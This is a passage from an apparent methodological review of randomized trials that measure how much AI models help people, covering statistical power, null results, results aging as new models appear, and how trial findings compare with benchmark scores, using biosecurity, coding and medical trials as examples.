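| Doubled odds, planned control rate | 18.8% | 31.7% | 192 | 58% |
| Tripled odds, actual control rate | 6.6% | 17.4% | 150 | 67% |
| Doubled odds, actual control rate | 6.6% | 12.3% | 437 | 34% |

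The last figure is close to the 36% that Hong and colleagues report for a doubling of the odds. They report 73% for a tripling. The formula may overestimate power somewhat here, because there were so few successes that the researchers replaced the planned test with Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative.

The table also shows that low success rates were only part of the problem. The plan was based on AI nearly tripling the odds of success. Even if the control group had succeeded at the planned rate, the trial would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a doubling of those odds.

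The forecasts came from a survey of subject-matter experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They were too high, but closer to the actual results than the researchers' own assumptions. The researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. These errors multiplied because the main outcome required success at every core task. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, which would help, but estimating a rare success rate also requires many participants. With five successes in 76, the 95% interval for the control rate is about 3% to 14%, so detecting a doubling could require roughly 230 to 960 people per group.

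*Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) advises readers to disregard power calculated from the effect a study observed, because small studies estimate effects erratically. The 36% figure avoids this problem because it assumes a doubling of the observed control rate instead of using the observed effect.

### What a null result excludes

The p-value for the main outcome was 0.76, but readers can't tell from it which effects the trial ruled out. A trial with five people and one success in each group would have a p-value of 0.78 on the same test, and it would rule out almost no effects.

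In the laboratory trial, the interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of AI. This excludes both the 21.6-point benefit in the researchers' plan and the 15-point benefit in the experts' forecast. But the interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both the ratio of 2.1 implied by the plan and the 2.25 implied by the forecast.

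How reassuring the result is therefore depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. A difference of at most 6.9 points sounds small, but AI could still have doubled the number of people who succeed. The ratio is probably the better guide to risk, because attackers' success rate without AI would differ from that of Boston undergraduates, and a doubling would matter at almost any starting rate.

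*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring harmful uplift, recommends equivalence tests for such results. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if the interval, usually a 90% one, excludes anything larger. The result from Hong and colleagues would have passed with a limit of 10 percentage points but failed with a limit of twice the success rate, because the 90% interval reaches about 2.15 times. Researchers who pick the limit after seeing the data could therefore reach either conclusion.

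### Getting more information from each participant

Recruiting 437 people per group for eight weeks of laboratory work is unrealistic, so researchers look for other ways to gain power. Each of these methods depends on an assumption that would be unnecessary with a larger sample.

One option is to give each person several tasks. The tasks are not independent observations, because a person who is fast at one tends to be fast at the next. If $N$ observations come from people who each contribute $m$ of them, the equivalent number of independent observations is

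$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. METR's first trial had 246 tasks from 16 developers, or about 15 each. If $\rho$ were 0.1, they would be worth about 101 independent tasks, and if it were 0.3, about 46.

A trial can lose much of its statistical power when everyone in a cluster gets the same treatment. *Improving basic and translational science by accounting for litter-to-litter variation* (2012) gives an example from animal research, where littermates resemble each other. An experiment with 48 animals from six litters had a 30% chance of detecting an effect, while one with 20 animals from 20 litters had an almost 80% chance.

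METR avoided much of this loss by randomizing tasks within each developer, which cancels out differences in speed between developers. What doesn't cancel is variation in how much AI helps or hinders each developer. If tasks vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the effect of AI varies between $J$ developers with standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{J}}.$$

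More tasks from the same 16 people reduce only the first term. If METR's published standard error of 0.079, on the logarithmic scale, reflected only that term and $\tau$ were 0.2, the full standard error would be about 0.093, and the interval would run from 1% less time with AI to 43% more. An estimate for those 16 developers can leave out the second term, but an estimate for similar developers elsewhere has to include it. The design also assumes that working with AI on one task doesn't change how people do the next one without it.

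Researchers can also count intermediate steps, which more people reach. If 30% of the control group reached some milestone, detecting a doubling of the odds would take about 150 people per group instead of 437. This assumes that AI's effect on reaching the milestone indicates its effect on finishing. In the laboratory trial's DNA task, 29% of the AI group and 24% of the internet group reached the registered milestone, but a slightly smaller share of the AI group than of the internet group finished. The researchers' model of progress through the steps also assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. That may be wrong if AI is better at explaining which materials to order than at correcting clumsy technique.

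When participants must complete steps in sequence, those who fail early provide no information about later steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that everyone contributes data on every segment. However, researchers then have to assume that someone who can complete the segments separately could also complete them in a row, using the imperfect materials they made in earlier segments.

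Adjusting for first ratings greatly reduces the number of people a persuasion trial needs, but novices in a laboratory have no earlier score to adjust for. Hong and colleagues found that previous experience with biology or language models hardly predicted who would grow cells successfully. Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test did predict success, with the odds 1.9 times as high for each additional standard deviation in score. But only 127 people took that test, at the end of the study, so access to AI could have affected their scores or who was still there to take it.

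Finally, a Bayesian model can pool several outcomes. Hong and colleagues' model treats the effects of AI on the five tasks as related, so evidence about one task shifts the estimates for the others. For the main outcome, the raw data gave a success ratio of 0.79, while the model gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is about half as wide as the original interval. Without pooling, the trial would have needed nearly four times as many participants to reach the same precision.

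The pooled estimate also points in the opposite direction from the raw one, mostly because the AI group did better on other tasks. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps with all laboratory work in much the same way. It may not, since the AI models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong. The data can hardly settle the question, because the pooled statistical model predicted data left out of the fitting only slightly better than one that treated the tasks separately.

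### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

Low power also makes statistically significant results likely to overstate the effect. In the invented trial with 40 data analysts, the standard error was 9.5 minutes, so an estimated saving must be at least $1.96 \times 9.5 \approx 18.6$ minutes to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the assistant really saves 10 minutes, the trial has about an 18% chance of producing such an estimate, which would be at least 1.86 times the true saving. Such estimates average about 24 minutes.

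If many companies run the same trial and only the significant results attract attention, readers will conclude that the assistant saves 24 minutes, even if nobody does anything wrong. With 400 analysts, the standard error would be 3 minutes, about 92% of trials would be significant, and the average estimate among those trials would be 10.5 minutes.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It could partly explain why the first Copilot experiment found a larger time saving than later ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original estimates, and recommends caution about single AI trials. Selective reporting and changed circumstances could also contribute to that drop.

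Testing several outcomes makes the problem worse. If AI had no effect and the laboratory trial's five tasks were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$. Hong and colleagues did not correct for this, reasoning that each task measures a different skill. The only significant difference in success rates was in growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session. Even if that benefit is real, the trial therefore probably overestimates its size.

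### Choosing the error rates

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10 or 20% risk of missing an effect of the size they planned for. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that safety trials should reverse these priorities, because overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than restricting a harmless one. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern at the usual 5% significance level, and lenient corrections for testing multiple outcomes, since strict ones can hide real risks.

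*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early studies set precedents and researchers in the field have many ways to analyse their data. It allows less stringent thresholds for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

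Both proposals require larger trials. Detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6%, with a one-sided test, would take about 550 people per group for 95% power, 760 for the 0.005 threshold with 90% power, and 910 for both. The guidelines suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nothing better is known. For a measured outcome, the sample size is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{d^2},$$

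where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations and the two $z$ values come from the chosen error rates. With a two-sided threshold of 0.005 and 80% power, this gives 167 to 296 people per group. By comparison, the median study that Paskov and colleagues covered had 110 participants in total.

If researchers can't recruit more people, a stricter significance threshold means more missed effects. Suppose, for example, that AI is equally likely to have no effect or to double the odds of success, and that a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed effect as a loss of 10. With 76 people per group, the average loss depends on the threshold as follows.

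| One-sided threshold | Chance of detecting a doubling | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9% | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 3.3 |
| 0.20 | 65% | 1.9 |

A company that ignored the trial and always added safeguards would have an average loss of only 0.5. With losses this unequal, a trial of that size can't justify leaving safeguards out at any of these thresholds.

The strict threshold is therefore better suited to a claim that AI makes analysts faster than to a decision about whether a model is safe. The danger is treating "not significant" as "no effect", which the guidelines also discourage. Under the guidelines, researchers should report exact p-values and intervals and describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. The guidelines also mention equivalence tests as a way to show that an effect is small.

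Romero-Severson and colleagues would give up formal tests in uplift studies altogether. This is sensible for a pilot with ten participants, since no threshold would make such a trial conclusive. In a larger trial, the variation between people that worries them widens the interval but doesn't make it useless, so researchers can drop the yes-or-no test and still report the interval.

Their advice on choosing a task also affects power. They recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any benefit from AI is visible. If AI raised the success rate from zero to 10%, a trial would need only about 77 people per group according to the formula for two proportions, though the formula is rough for such small counts. The laboratory trial nearly met this condition, since only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. But the task was almost as hard for people with AI, so most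 people in both groups failed.

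## Results that are out of date when published

More participants would have made the laboratory trial of biology novices more precise, but it would still have measured the effect of models from mid-2025. Fieldwork ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. During that time, four new models in turn reached the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

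### Six trials and their delays

The table shows the dates of six trials and the model with the highest index score when the results first came out.

| Trial | Fieldwork | AI tested | First published | Delay after fieldwork | Top model then | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, consultants | 2023 | GPT-4 | Sept 2023 | At most 6 months | GPT-4 | March 2026 |
| Cui and colleagues, company developers | Sept 2022 – Dec 2023 | Copilot autocomplete | 2024 | Up to a year | o1 by December | 2026 |
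| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK persuasion | Dec 2024 – May 2025 | 19 models, including GPT-4.5 | July 2025 | 2 months | o3-pro | Dec 2025 |
| METR, first trial | Feb – June 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 10 July 2025 | 10 to 40 days | o3-pro | None |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 26 June – 22 Aug 2025 | Newest models from three companies | 18 Feb 2026 | 180 days | GPT-5.3 Codex | None |
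| METR, second trial | From Aug 2025 | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex | 24 Feb 2026 | About 6 months after the start | GPT-5.3 Codex | None |

The consultant trial was still current when it first came out, because GPT-4 led the index for about a year. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted just over three months. The journal version of the consultant trial appeared when GPT-5.4 Pro was the top model, 32 points above GPT-4. Citing it as a 2026 study could easily suggest that it tested a 2026 model.

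The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch's analysis also found that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The fieldwork for the laboratory trial took eight weeks. If a trial of that length starts with the leading model, another model will usually have overtaken it by the end, even before any delay in publication.

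However, counting how often the top model changes overstates how fast results go out of date, because some new top models are barely better. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. The difference in scores is more informative. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points in 180 days. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 6 points more than GPT-5, which participants could use near the end of the laboratory trial, and 9 points more than o3, which they could use from the start. GPT-5.5 scores about 9 points more than GPT-5. These scores have uncertainty intervals several points wide, and nobody knows how many more novices would succeed for each extra point.

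Publishing quickly only partly solves the problem. METR released its first result within weeks, but the fieldwork had taken about five months, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already 6 points behind the leader when the result came out.

### Users, controls and tasks age too

The measured effect of AI could change as people got better at using it, even if nobody released another model. Hong and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, about twice the share in 2023. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought a complete novice would gain little from AI at first but might succeed with the same tool after six months of practice. Another complained that studies mix up how well people use AI today with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. A trial with today's users measures only current use, but people worried about safety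 often want to know how well people will use the model later.

The control condition is also getting harder to maintain. To create a group with the internet but no AI, Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results as well as chatbots. Most people's internet now includes AI, and some people may refuse to take part if they have to work without it, as METR found with developers. People used to AI may have become slower without it, which would make AI look more useful even if it hadn't improved.

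If researchers instead let the control group use its ordinary tools, they measure only what the newest model adds to older AI. Paskov and colleagues report one practitioner's worry about a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline shifts so gradually that nobody notices the total change. Suppose each of five successive models cuts the time for a task by 5% compared with the one before. Together they cut it by $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$. The earlier trial with 40 data analysts had a standard error of 9.5 minutes on a 100-minute task, so five trials with the same precision, one per model, would probably each find no clear effect.

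People choose different tasks when they have better tools. Some developers in METR's second trial said they took on different kinds of task with coding agents, to make use of what the agents do well. A fixed task avoids this, but it may become one that few people still do by hand. The freelancers who worked without AI in the first Copilot experiment took more than two hours to write a small web server, which a current agent can write with hardly any help.

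METR's returning developers went from an estimated slowdown in the first trial to an estimated speedup in the second. Between the trials, they had also gained experience with AI, switched tools, chosen new tasks and accepted lower pay, so the difference between the estimates is a poor measure of how much the models had improved.

### Models that change during a trial

The laboratory trial gave its AI group new models as they came out. It added GPT-5 on 7 August, in session 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in session 35. The group could therefore use GPT-5 in 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 in only five.

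The comparison between the groups was still fair, since everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time and nobody in the control group did. But because new models came out during the trial, it measured the effect of eight weeks' access to whatever three companies offered, rather than the effect of any particular model. That is arguably more useful to know, because a real novice would also switch to a better model when one came out.

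The change makes it harder to compare tasks. Participants could not start measuring RNA until session 23, so the AI group had GPT-5 for 12 of the 17 sessions in which that task was open (71%), compared with 31% of sessions in the whole trial. If AI seemed more helpful with a later task, the newer model could be the reason. Comparing results before and after 7 August wouldn't show whether GPT-5 was better, because by then participants had more practice and many had already finished the easier tasks.

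Unannounced changes to a model are worse. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update and the team could no longer access the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues think the threat to a valid comparison is greatest when participants have different versions at the same time.

Suppose an update doubles the time the assistant saves the data analysts, from 20 minutes to 40. If both groups work throughout the trial and the update reaches everyone halfway through, the company will measure a saving of about 30 minutes. That is a fair average, but it depends on the date of the update. If the company instead updates the most active users first, a comparison of heavy and light users will make the update's improvement look like an effect of practice. The overall comparison still measures the effect of being offered the assistant, but it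 does not separate the effects of the two versions.

The comparison between the groups becomes unreliable if the change coincides with the assignment. For example, a company with too few licences might test the control group in spring and the AI group in autumn, and anything else that changed over the summer would then look like an effect of AI. A change can also affect the control group. If its search engine starts answering questions with AI halfway through the trial, the measured effect will shrink even though the assistant is as good as before.

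### What an old result can still support

A benefit found with an old model is often a reasonable lower bound for a newer one. If GPT-4 helped consultants plan a product launch, a better model used in the same way should help at least as much. This assumes that the newer model doesn't refuse more requests and that the comparison is still with people working without AI.

Old models also stay in use. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models on the index since January 2026, which is shorter than the laboratory trial's delay. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released three weeks before the trial's results, scored slightly higher than o3. The results therefore still described a level of general capability that people could get without a company's safeguards, though a similar index score doesn't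 guarantee similar knowledge of biology.

Findings about why AI did or didn't help can stay accurate longer than estimates of how much it helped, especially if the reason lies with the user. Physicians gained little from using GPT-4, although it did much better alone, and two years later kidney specialists still failed to adopt about half of GPT-5's useful corrections. Explanations based on a model's mistakes, such as the wrong DNA sequences in the laboratory trial, go out of date sooner. Hong and colleagues say that newer specialized biology tools, such as Biomni Lab, already make fewer such errors.

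An old null result is much weaker evidence about a new model. Imagine that, before the laboratory trial, someone thought there was a 30% chance that the tested models doubled novices' odds of success and a 70% chance that they had no effect. If the tested models had no effect, this person sees a 20% chance that the next generation would double the odds. (If the tested models did double them, so would the next generation.) Without a trial, the probability for the new models is

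$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 44\%.$$

The trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling, so it would miss one 64% of the time. After the null result, the probability that the tested models doubled the odds falls to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.64}{0.30 \times 0.64 + 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 22\%,$$

and the probability for the new models falls to $0.22 + 0.78 \times 0.20 \approx 38\%$. The null result has lowered it by only 6 percentage points. A much larger trial with 95% power would have brought the probability for the tested models down to 2%, but it would still be about 22% for the new ones. Nearly all of what remains comes from the change of model, which more participants can't reduce. The starting probabilities are invented, but the same limit applies to any null result about an older model.

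A null result is more reassuring if the main obstacle has little to do with the model. Novices may have failed because they lacked manual skill. If so, better written instructions would help only a little. This explanation fits participants' preference for YouTube over any single model, but it doesn't account for the wrong DNA sequences. Better models could prevent those errors, and Hong and colleagues think new interfaces, such as augmented reality, might convey manual skills better than text. They conclude that biosecurity policy can't rest on a fixed judgement about current models and needs continuing tests with people.

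### Ways to slow the ageing

The easiest remedy is to state the date clearly. METR put "Early-2025" in the title of its first trial, and Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in theirs, so readers can tell how old the AI was without searching the methods section.

Paskov and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers for the length of a study. This prevents unannounced changes to the model during the study, but does not by itself make the results more current. Fixed versions would be more useful in repeated trials, where researchers could run a second wave and randomly assign people to the old model, the new model or no AI.

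Suppose the old assistant saved analysts 20 minutes in the first wave. In the second wave it saves 26 minutes and the new one saves 35. The 9-minute difference is due to the model, because the analysts in that wave were assigned at random. The old assistant's extra 6 minutes must have another cause, such as more practice with AI, a different control condition or chance. To detect the 9-minute difference with 80% power, the company would need about 170 analysts per group, more than 500 in total. Pay, recruitment and tasks also need to stay as similar as possible between waves, which they did not in METR's two trials.

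Researchers can also publish sooner. If Hong and colleagues had released their results two months after fieldwork, as the UK persuasion researchers did, the top model at publication would have been GPT-5 Pro, which scored almost the same as GPT-5. Some of the delay may have been hard to avoid, since an advisory board had to assess the risks of publication. METR released the data from its second trial even though it considered the estimates unreliable, which let outsiders analyse the missing tasks while the question was still current.

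Publishing before fieldwork ends is riskier than waiting, because early results could change how the remaining participants behave. Testing the data halfway through and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, also raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%, though researchers can correct for this by setting stricter thresholds in advance.

Companies could also randomize the order in which customers or employees get a new product. Paskov and colleagues quote a practitioner who considers this inexpensive, because companies often release products in stages anyway. Cui and colleagues used data from such rollouts, which the companies ran as part of their ordinary business, but the journal article still came out at least two years after the last fieldwork. The control group also lasts only until everyone has access, which took just weeks at the manufacturer.

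A company could run another small trial of this kind with every new version. Most of these trials would compare the new model with the previous one, so researchers would have to add up the steps to estimate the total benefit of AI. The errors would add up too, and after five equally precise and independent trials, the standard error of the total on a logarithmic scale would be $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times that of a single step. Rollouts are also of little use for studying misuse, because a company can't observe most of what attackers do with a product and observes the rest only after releasing the model.

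## How often trials overturned benchmark conclusions

Trials are slow and go out of date, so it matters how often their results differ from what people expected based on benchmark scores. These expectations are conclusions people draw from the scores, such as that developers will work faster, and a trial can support or contradict them.

### A rule for the comparison

If someone forecast the size of the effect before seeing the result, that forecast is the expected effect. If nobody did, but the researchers also scored the model alone, the expected effect is at least half the difference between the model's score and the score of people working without it. The remaining trials are judged only on the direction of the effect, on the assumption that a model that does a task well will help people do it.

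A trial result is a reversal if it shows a clear effect in the opposite direction, a weaker effect if it falls short of the expected size, and a stronger effect if it clearly exceeds the forecast or the model's whole lead. A clear benefit that meets the expectation is an agreement. If the confidence interval includes both no effect and the expected effect, the trial was too small to distinguish between them, and the pair is undecided.

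Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made the most direct comparison. They took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and had 650 online workers answer some alone and others with a chatbot, randomly assigned to be either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They also gave both models the same questions without a user. The expected effect is GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-8b in that test.

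In the table, "implied" means that the conclusion rests only on the general assumption that a capable model helps.

| Trial | Conclusion | Who drew it | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, freelance programmers | AI saves time | Implied | 56% less time (21 to 89%) | Agreement |
| Paradis and colleagues, Google engineers | AI saves time | Implied | 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) | Undecided |
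| Cui and colleagues, company developers | AI raises output | Implied | 26% more pull requests (6 to 46%) | Agreement |
| Becker and colleagues, open-source developers | AI cuts time by 38 to 39% | Economists and machine learning experts | 19% more time (2 to 39%) | Reversal |
| METR (2026), second trial | AI saves time | Implied | 4 to 18% less time, both intervals include zero | Undecided |
| Nadgir and colleagues, reproducing papers | An agent that scores 100% saves time | Implied | About twice as fast | Agreement |
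| Chang and colleagues, benchmark questions | GPT-4o is 25 points better than Llama | Model scores | 5 to 9 points better with users | Weaker effect |
| Bean and colleagues, UK public | Chatbots help people name a condition | Model score (94.9%) | Odds 1.76 times as high without a chatbot (1.45 to 2.13) | Reversal |
| Goh and colleagues, US physicians | GPT-4 has an 18-point lead to pass on | Model score | +2 points (−4 to 8) | Weaker effect |
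| Everett and colleagues, physicians | GPT-4 has a 12-point lead to pass on | Model score | +7 to 10 points | Agreement |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney specialists | GPT-5 has a 40-point lead to pass on | Model score | +20 points | Agreement |
| Zhang and colleagues, written biology | AI gives novices expert-level help | Researchers and policy experts | Odds 4.16 times as high with AI (2.63 to 6.87) | Agreement |
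| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | AI raises success from 12 to 27% | Biology experts and superforecasters | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Undecided |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 persuasion trials | Replies with a higher automatic score persuade more | The researchers | +2.32 points (open models), +0.63 (commercial) | Agreement |

Of the 14 pairs, seven agreed, three were undecided, two showed weaker effects in the trial and two reversed. None showed a stronger effect, partly because of the rule. A trial couldn't count as stronger if only the direction of its effect was expected, and a medical trial could count only if people did clearly better with the model than the model did alone.

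The expectation comes from forecasts of the trial's result in only two of the fourteen trials, and in both, the forecasters overestimated the benefit of AI.

### Cases that could go either way

METR's finding that AI slowed developers down overturns a benchmark conclusion only if benchmark scores implied a speedup. Scores alone don't imply one, since a model can solve many issues and still slow a developer down. But Becker and colleagues describe a consensus that AI speeds up programming, and call it unsurprising given the benchmark results. The forecasters probably shared that view. They may also have relied on earlier trials that found time savings on assigned tasks, and to that extent METR's result contradicted those trials as much as the benchmarks.

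The laboratory biology trial counts as undecided on its primary outcome only because the table uses the ratio of the success rates. If the table used the difference in percentage points, the result would count as a weaker effect.

The written biology trial agrees with benchmarks largely because its tasks were benchmarks, so it was unlikely to contradict them. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the trial would probably belong under "weaker effect" if its results were compared with the models' own scores.

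The kidney trial barely counts as an agreement, because specialists improved by 51% of GPT-5's lead. The UK medical trial counts as a reversal only for naming conditions, not for choosing what to do.

The table omits the brand project on which consultants did worse with GPT-4. The researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail, so the result is consistent with what the model could do. It would count as a third reversal if compared with GPT-4's general reputation. The table also omits the trials that compared AI with human persuaders, because persuasion has no answer key and there was no established score for the results to contradict.

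### Why two in fourteen is not a rate

People are more likely to hear about a trial if its result is surprising. Suppose 10 of 100 trials reverse the benchmark conclusion, and 90% of the reversals become well known but only 30% of the other trials do. Someone collecting well-known trials would find 9 reversals and 27 others, so reversals would make up 25% of the collection but only 10% of all trials.

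Researchers also choose which uses of AI to test. Becker and colleagues studied highly experienced developers partly because earlier work had tended to find larger benefits for less experienced people. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory because written benchmarks leave out manual skill. These were good reasons to run the trials, but they make a gap between benchmark and trial results more likely than it would be in a random sample of uses.

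Other kinds of selection favour AI. A company that tests its own product may be slower to publish a disappointing result. Secrecy could bias the published record in either direction, because outsiders don't know what the unpublished studies described to Paskov and colleagues found.

In the literature on coding assistants, Wittig and colleagues counted 76 results that papers tested statistically and 54 that papers described only as a tendency. Of the tested results, 54% were positive and 32% were neutral, compared with 81% and 6% of the tendencies. About 13% were negative in both groups. Researchers who report informally therefore seem to leave out null results more than negative ones. These shares are rough because several results often came from one paper.

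### What hundreds of experiments have in common

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it depends less on which trials became famous. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations to put speed, accuracy and quality on one scale. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, that moves an average person to about the 70th percentile of those working without AI.

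In 54 of the experiments, researchers had also scored the AI alone. There, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores exaggerates this shortfall a little, because the higher of two noisy averages is usually too high. If both were equally good and each average came from 50 observations, the error would be about

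$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.08$$

standard deviations, so it could explain only a small part of the 0.35.

The score a model gets working alone in one of these experiments is in effect a small benchmark result on the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained much more from AI when it was better than they were, so these scores help predict who will benefit. But they are a poor guide to how well people will do with the model. Similarly, most of the clear results in the table are in the expected direction, but people often gain less than the model's score would allow.

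The same team's 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older, non-generative AI and found a benefit of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. The interval for the new shortfall includes 0.23, so there is no clear evidence that the shortfall has changed. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall shortfall or gain among its studies from 2022–23.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, better models could help people more and still leave them further behind the score the model gets alone.

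The average is a poor guide to any single trial, because real differences between experiments account for about 93% of the variation in results. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits from AI, which could mean that small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished, although a standard method estimated the number of missing studies at zero. The team included only peer-reviewed papers, so the average leaves out METR's trials and the laboratory biology trial.

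AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. A model from another company rechecked random samples of 30 papers and agreed with 83% of the final decisions about which papers to include. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked samples of the same size themselves but describe these checks as too small to establish reliability.

### How well people forecast trial results

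Experts' forecasts show what people had concluded before a trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory biology trial. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and 40% with AI. The median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The differences between the forecaster groups were not statistically significant.

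The superforecasters did better mainly at predicting how hard the tasks were. Their median forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third. The virologists were furthest off on the success rates but arguably no worse on the relative effect of AI. However, a ratio of two medians is only a rough summary of a group's opinion.

A trial can fall short of forecasts even when forecasters have read the benchmarks correctly. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects across social science. After learning the result, the forecasters in the biology survey predicted a 7% success rate with AI for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. That is a large correction from 27%, and with better models it could prove too low.

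AI models may now forecast the results of some trials fairly well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast the results of economics studies from their registered plans. Nearly all the studies were randomized, and their results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.15 and 0.20 standard deviations. Some of the model's error comes from noise in the studies themselves. Among studies where Vivalt could subtract that noise, the model's mean squared error was 62% lower than that of predicting no effect.

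These forecasts were also slightly too large. When the model predicted an effect one unit larger, the reported effect was on average 0.86 units larger. Trials of a new AI model may be harder to forecast than most economics studies, because no earlier trial has used that model.

### Where the gaps appear

The evidence is mixed on whether users' inexperience explains the gap between trials and benchmarks. Members of the public did worse with a chatbot, but biology novices improved greatly on written questions, and the developers whom AI slowed down were experts. Physical work is also a plausible cause, though the evidence comes from one large trial whose main result is inconclusive. The evidence on long tasks is indirect. Wittig and colleagues found three papers that linked more complex programming tasks to smaller benefits, but complex tasks aren't necessarily long.

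The medical trials' results correlate more consistently with whether the model received all the relevant information. Everett's physicians and the kidney specialists didn't have to describe the case to the model in their own words, and both groups gained at least half of the model's lead. Goh's physicians and the UK public had to write their own prompts, and they improved little or did worse. Software developers have a similar problem, because they can't easily put years of unwritten knowledge about a project into a prompt. However, no trial in the table randomized how much information the model received, so other differences between the trials could explain the results.

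Vaccaro and colleagues found larger benefits in experiments where people and AI divided the work or the AI explained its answers. They treat these findings as hypotheses because the experiments differed in many ways at once and they did not correct for the number of comparisons.

A trial can underestimate what people will do once they have more practice and better tools, so a gap between its result and the benchmark's doesn't always mean the benchmark was wrong. In his article for METR, Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials in biology overestimate or underestimate real effects.

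Longer benchmarks with realistic tasks should come closer to what users experience, but few people have compared them with trials, and the results so far disagree. People reproduced papers much faster with an agent, as CORE-Bench scores suggested they would. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, which also uses real tasks, coincided with a slowdown. METR's check with project maintainers suggests that stricter grading would remove part of the mismatch between those scores and the slowdown, without making the tasks longer.

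Chang and colleagues give the clearest example of a benchmark that came closer to users' results. When they made the models answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, the models' accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. But the scores still predicted users' accuracy on individual questions poorly. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if users had done as well as the model.

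## Human trials in safety decisions and in capabilities work

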